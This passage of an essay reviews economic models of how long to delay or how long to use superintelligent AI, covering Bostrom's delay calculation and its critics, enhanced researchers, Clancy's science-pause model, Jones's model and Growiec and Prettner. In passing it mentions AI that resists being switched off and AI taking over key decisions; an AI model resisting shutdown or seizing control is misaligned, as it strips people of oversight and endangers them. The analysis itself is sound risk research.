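The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The two rates differ because most people die late in life, while in the model everyone has the same chance of dying every year.

For a delay of a few years, the relevant death rate is the actual one. Using 0.75% in the formula changes the best choice for a 20% risk falling by 5% a year from launching immediately to waiting about 10 years. The best wait would really be slightly shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

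The assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years matters as much. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same example would justify a delay of about 12 years, even at the original 2.5% death rate. So a preference for haste depends on the belief that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing for almost everyone. One reader objected that only billionaires might get the treatments. In that case, average life expectancy would hardly rise.

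### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. He argues that many existing people, himself included, care about them, so a calculation about existing people should include that concern. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but only those already alive, and argues that it roughly cancels out because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live.

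Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is open to this objection, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission and building superintelligence would put all eight billion people in the patient's position.

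A commenter on the version of the paper posted online for discussion applied the same reasoning to the past. Every earlier generation was also going to die, so each could have justified gambling humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of people killed. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of humanity, with 1,400 more years for the rest. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

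Bostrom replied to several of these commenters that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complicated view, and that he does not regard them as the only correct standard. His earlier papers had worked out what follows from counting all future people, and he saw value in doing the same for another well-known position. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live millennia from now.

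He replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and does not make the risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out fairness and the declining value of additional years, and killing people may differ morally from letting technology proceed. He also agreed that if people became safe individually and collectively, even people alive today would be better off with much slower AI development.

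These replies are fair given the paper's stated purpose, but they leave little support for its practical advice, because even a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader recalculated the delays on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases in the paper's main table.

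### Raising people who could solve the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares accept a much longer delay, which they hope smarter humans will make it possible to end. As Bostrom describes their plan, a team of genetically engineered geniuses would help humanity move safely to superintelligence.

By Binder's formula, enhancing researchers could shorten the best delay and raise the chance of success. Suppose the launch risk starts at 99%, ordinary researchers can reduce it by only 1% a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The best delay is then about 239 years, with a 72% chance of success. If a generation of enhanced researchers raises the rate of risk reduction to 5% a year after 30 years, the best delay falls to about 102 years and the chance of success rises to 88%.

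A delay meant to raise a generation with genetically enhanced intelligence would need to last roughly 30 years at minimum. Even if parents could choose their children's genes for higher intelligence today, the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train. Geneticists would first have to learn which combinations of the many relevant genes are safe, and a mistake might appear only in adulthood. At present rates, about a quarter of the people now alive would die within 30 years, which is a large loss if one counts mainly their interests.

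The same researchers could help counter stagnation. In the idea production function, more capable people add to research effort even if the population is shrinking, and they could work on medicine and energy as well as AI. The gain would be limited, as with education, unless each generation could enhance the next one further.

Enhanced researchers could also make the wait more dangerous. People able to solve the alignment problem could also design deadlier pathogens and find cheaper ways to build AI, and some of them would not share their sponsors' caution. A ban would be harder to enforce against them than against today's scientists. Governments would need to monitor a small number of unusually capable people for decades, without driving away the ones whose help they needed.

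If governments banned human enhancement, as Scott Alexander expects, the rate of safety progress in the example would stay at 1% and the wait would last more than two centuries, long enough for falling populations and rigid institutions to matter. One commenter on Bostrom's paper thought smarter humans would be a much better option than superintelligence, because they could extend and improve life without the same danger. Even if so, enhancement depends on wider agreement. A company can build an AI system within a few years, while an enhancement programme needs public acceptance for a whole generation before it produces anything.

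### Pausing all of science for a year

The economist Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, considers a broader delay, asking whether the world would gain by pausing science for one year. The pause would postpone by a year the time when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature, but the world would lose a year's worth of discoveries.

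Clancy introduces his model with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. Engineered viruses become possible when the child is born and from then on add a yearly chance d of dying. If a year of science goes ahead, the family spends one more year exposed. A death in that year would end the child's life and prevent the grandchild's, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes.

The benefits reach only the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to spread. A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%, which Clancy values at 0.125% of a lifetime's wellbeing. World life expectancy was rising by about 0.34 years annually, and he credits science with 56% of that, worth another 0.26%. The break-even risk is the value of d at which costs equal benefits:

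2d = 0.125% + 0.26%, so d ≈ 0.2% a year

In his preferred, more detailed model, the break-even risk is 0.12%. He compares this with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which imply an added risk of 0.002% to 0.04% a year. Even the highest of these is a third of the break-even level, so by this estimate the pause would do more harm than good. Counting great-grandchildren as well strengthens the case for science, since each further generation keeps the benefits.

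The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. The specialists' forecasts of yearly extinction risk were about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, using the specialists' figures, speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament had only 14 biosecurity specialists, and neither group has a record of predicting extinction.

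Clancy's calculation is also about the average dollar or year of science. Restricting only the most dangerous virology could avoid much of the risk and lose few of the benefits. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that secrecy succeeds for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is coming soon, because it might provide defences against engineered viruses. A halt to AI would remove that reason, but delaying dangerous biology would still give people time to develop vaccines and monitoring on their own.

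The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much an AI halt might harm other research. If a 10-year halt slowed science by a tenth, the world would lose about one year of scientific progress, which would reduce the lifetime wellbeing of each person who would have benefited by roughly 0.4%. Lowering the chance of universal death by one percentage point would be worth more to the same people. The result would be different if AI were about to make science many times faster, because the halt would then prevent much more than a tenth of ordinary progress.

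### Using AI for a while and then stopping

In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones models how many years society should use AI before stopping, rather than how long it should wait before starting. In his model, which he compares to Russian roulette, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction for each year of use.

A simple calculation shows how the answer depends on how much people value life. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Using AI for another year then brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and an expected loss worth 6%, so people should use it. This multiple rises as people grow richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10, because the gain and the expected loss are then equal.

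How soon that happens depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the loss would exceed the gain from the start, and people should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Bostrom, summarizing Jones's results, notes that the best length of use is highly sensitive to this parameter and that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Longer life loses value more slowly than extra consumption does, which helps explain why Bostrom's own thresholds are so high.

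Stopping is harder in practice than in the model, because companies and governments would have built their work around the systems and the danger might come from AI that resists being switched off. Jones's simplest calculation also leaves out the dangers that AI could remove. Including them would favour longer use, for the same reason that a higher hazard rate shortens the best delay in Binder's model.

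Growiec and Prettner are more cautious. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they expect it to take over the most important decisions. They conclude that a planner acting on behalf of humanity, with a realistic aversion to risk, would spend large sums to reduce the chance of extinction. If the planner could not reduce that chance to zero, they might prefer never to develop such AI.

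Their result depends on whether wealth can keep making life better without limit. If even unlimited wealth could raise the value of a person's life by no more than a tenth, a launch with more than a 9% risk of killing everyone would not be worthwhile. Without such a limit, a large enough gain can outweigh any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would spend heavily on safety even then, and they think the world spends far too little on it.

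They also allow for extinction long after an apparently successful takeover, for instance when the AI acquires a new capability. That possibility undermines the assumption in Binder's model that a good launch ends the danger permanently. If AI left humanity with a permanent extinction risk of 0.2% a year, launching it would be worse for survival than waiting indefinitely at 0.1%, even if the launch itself were perfectly safe.
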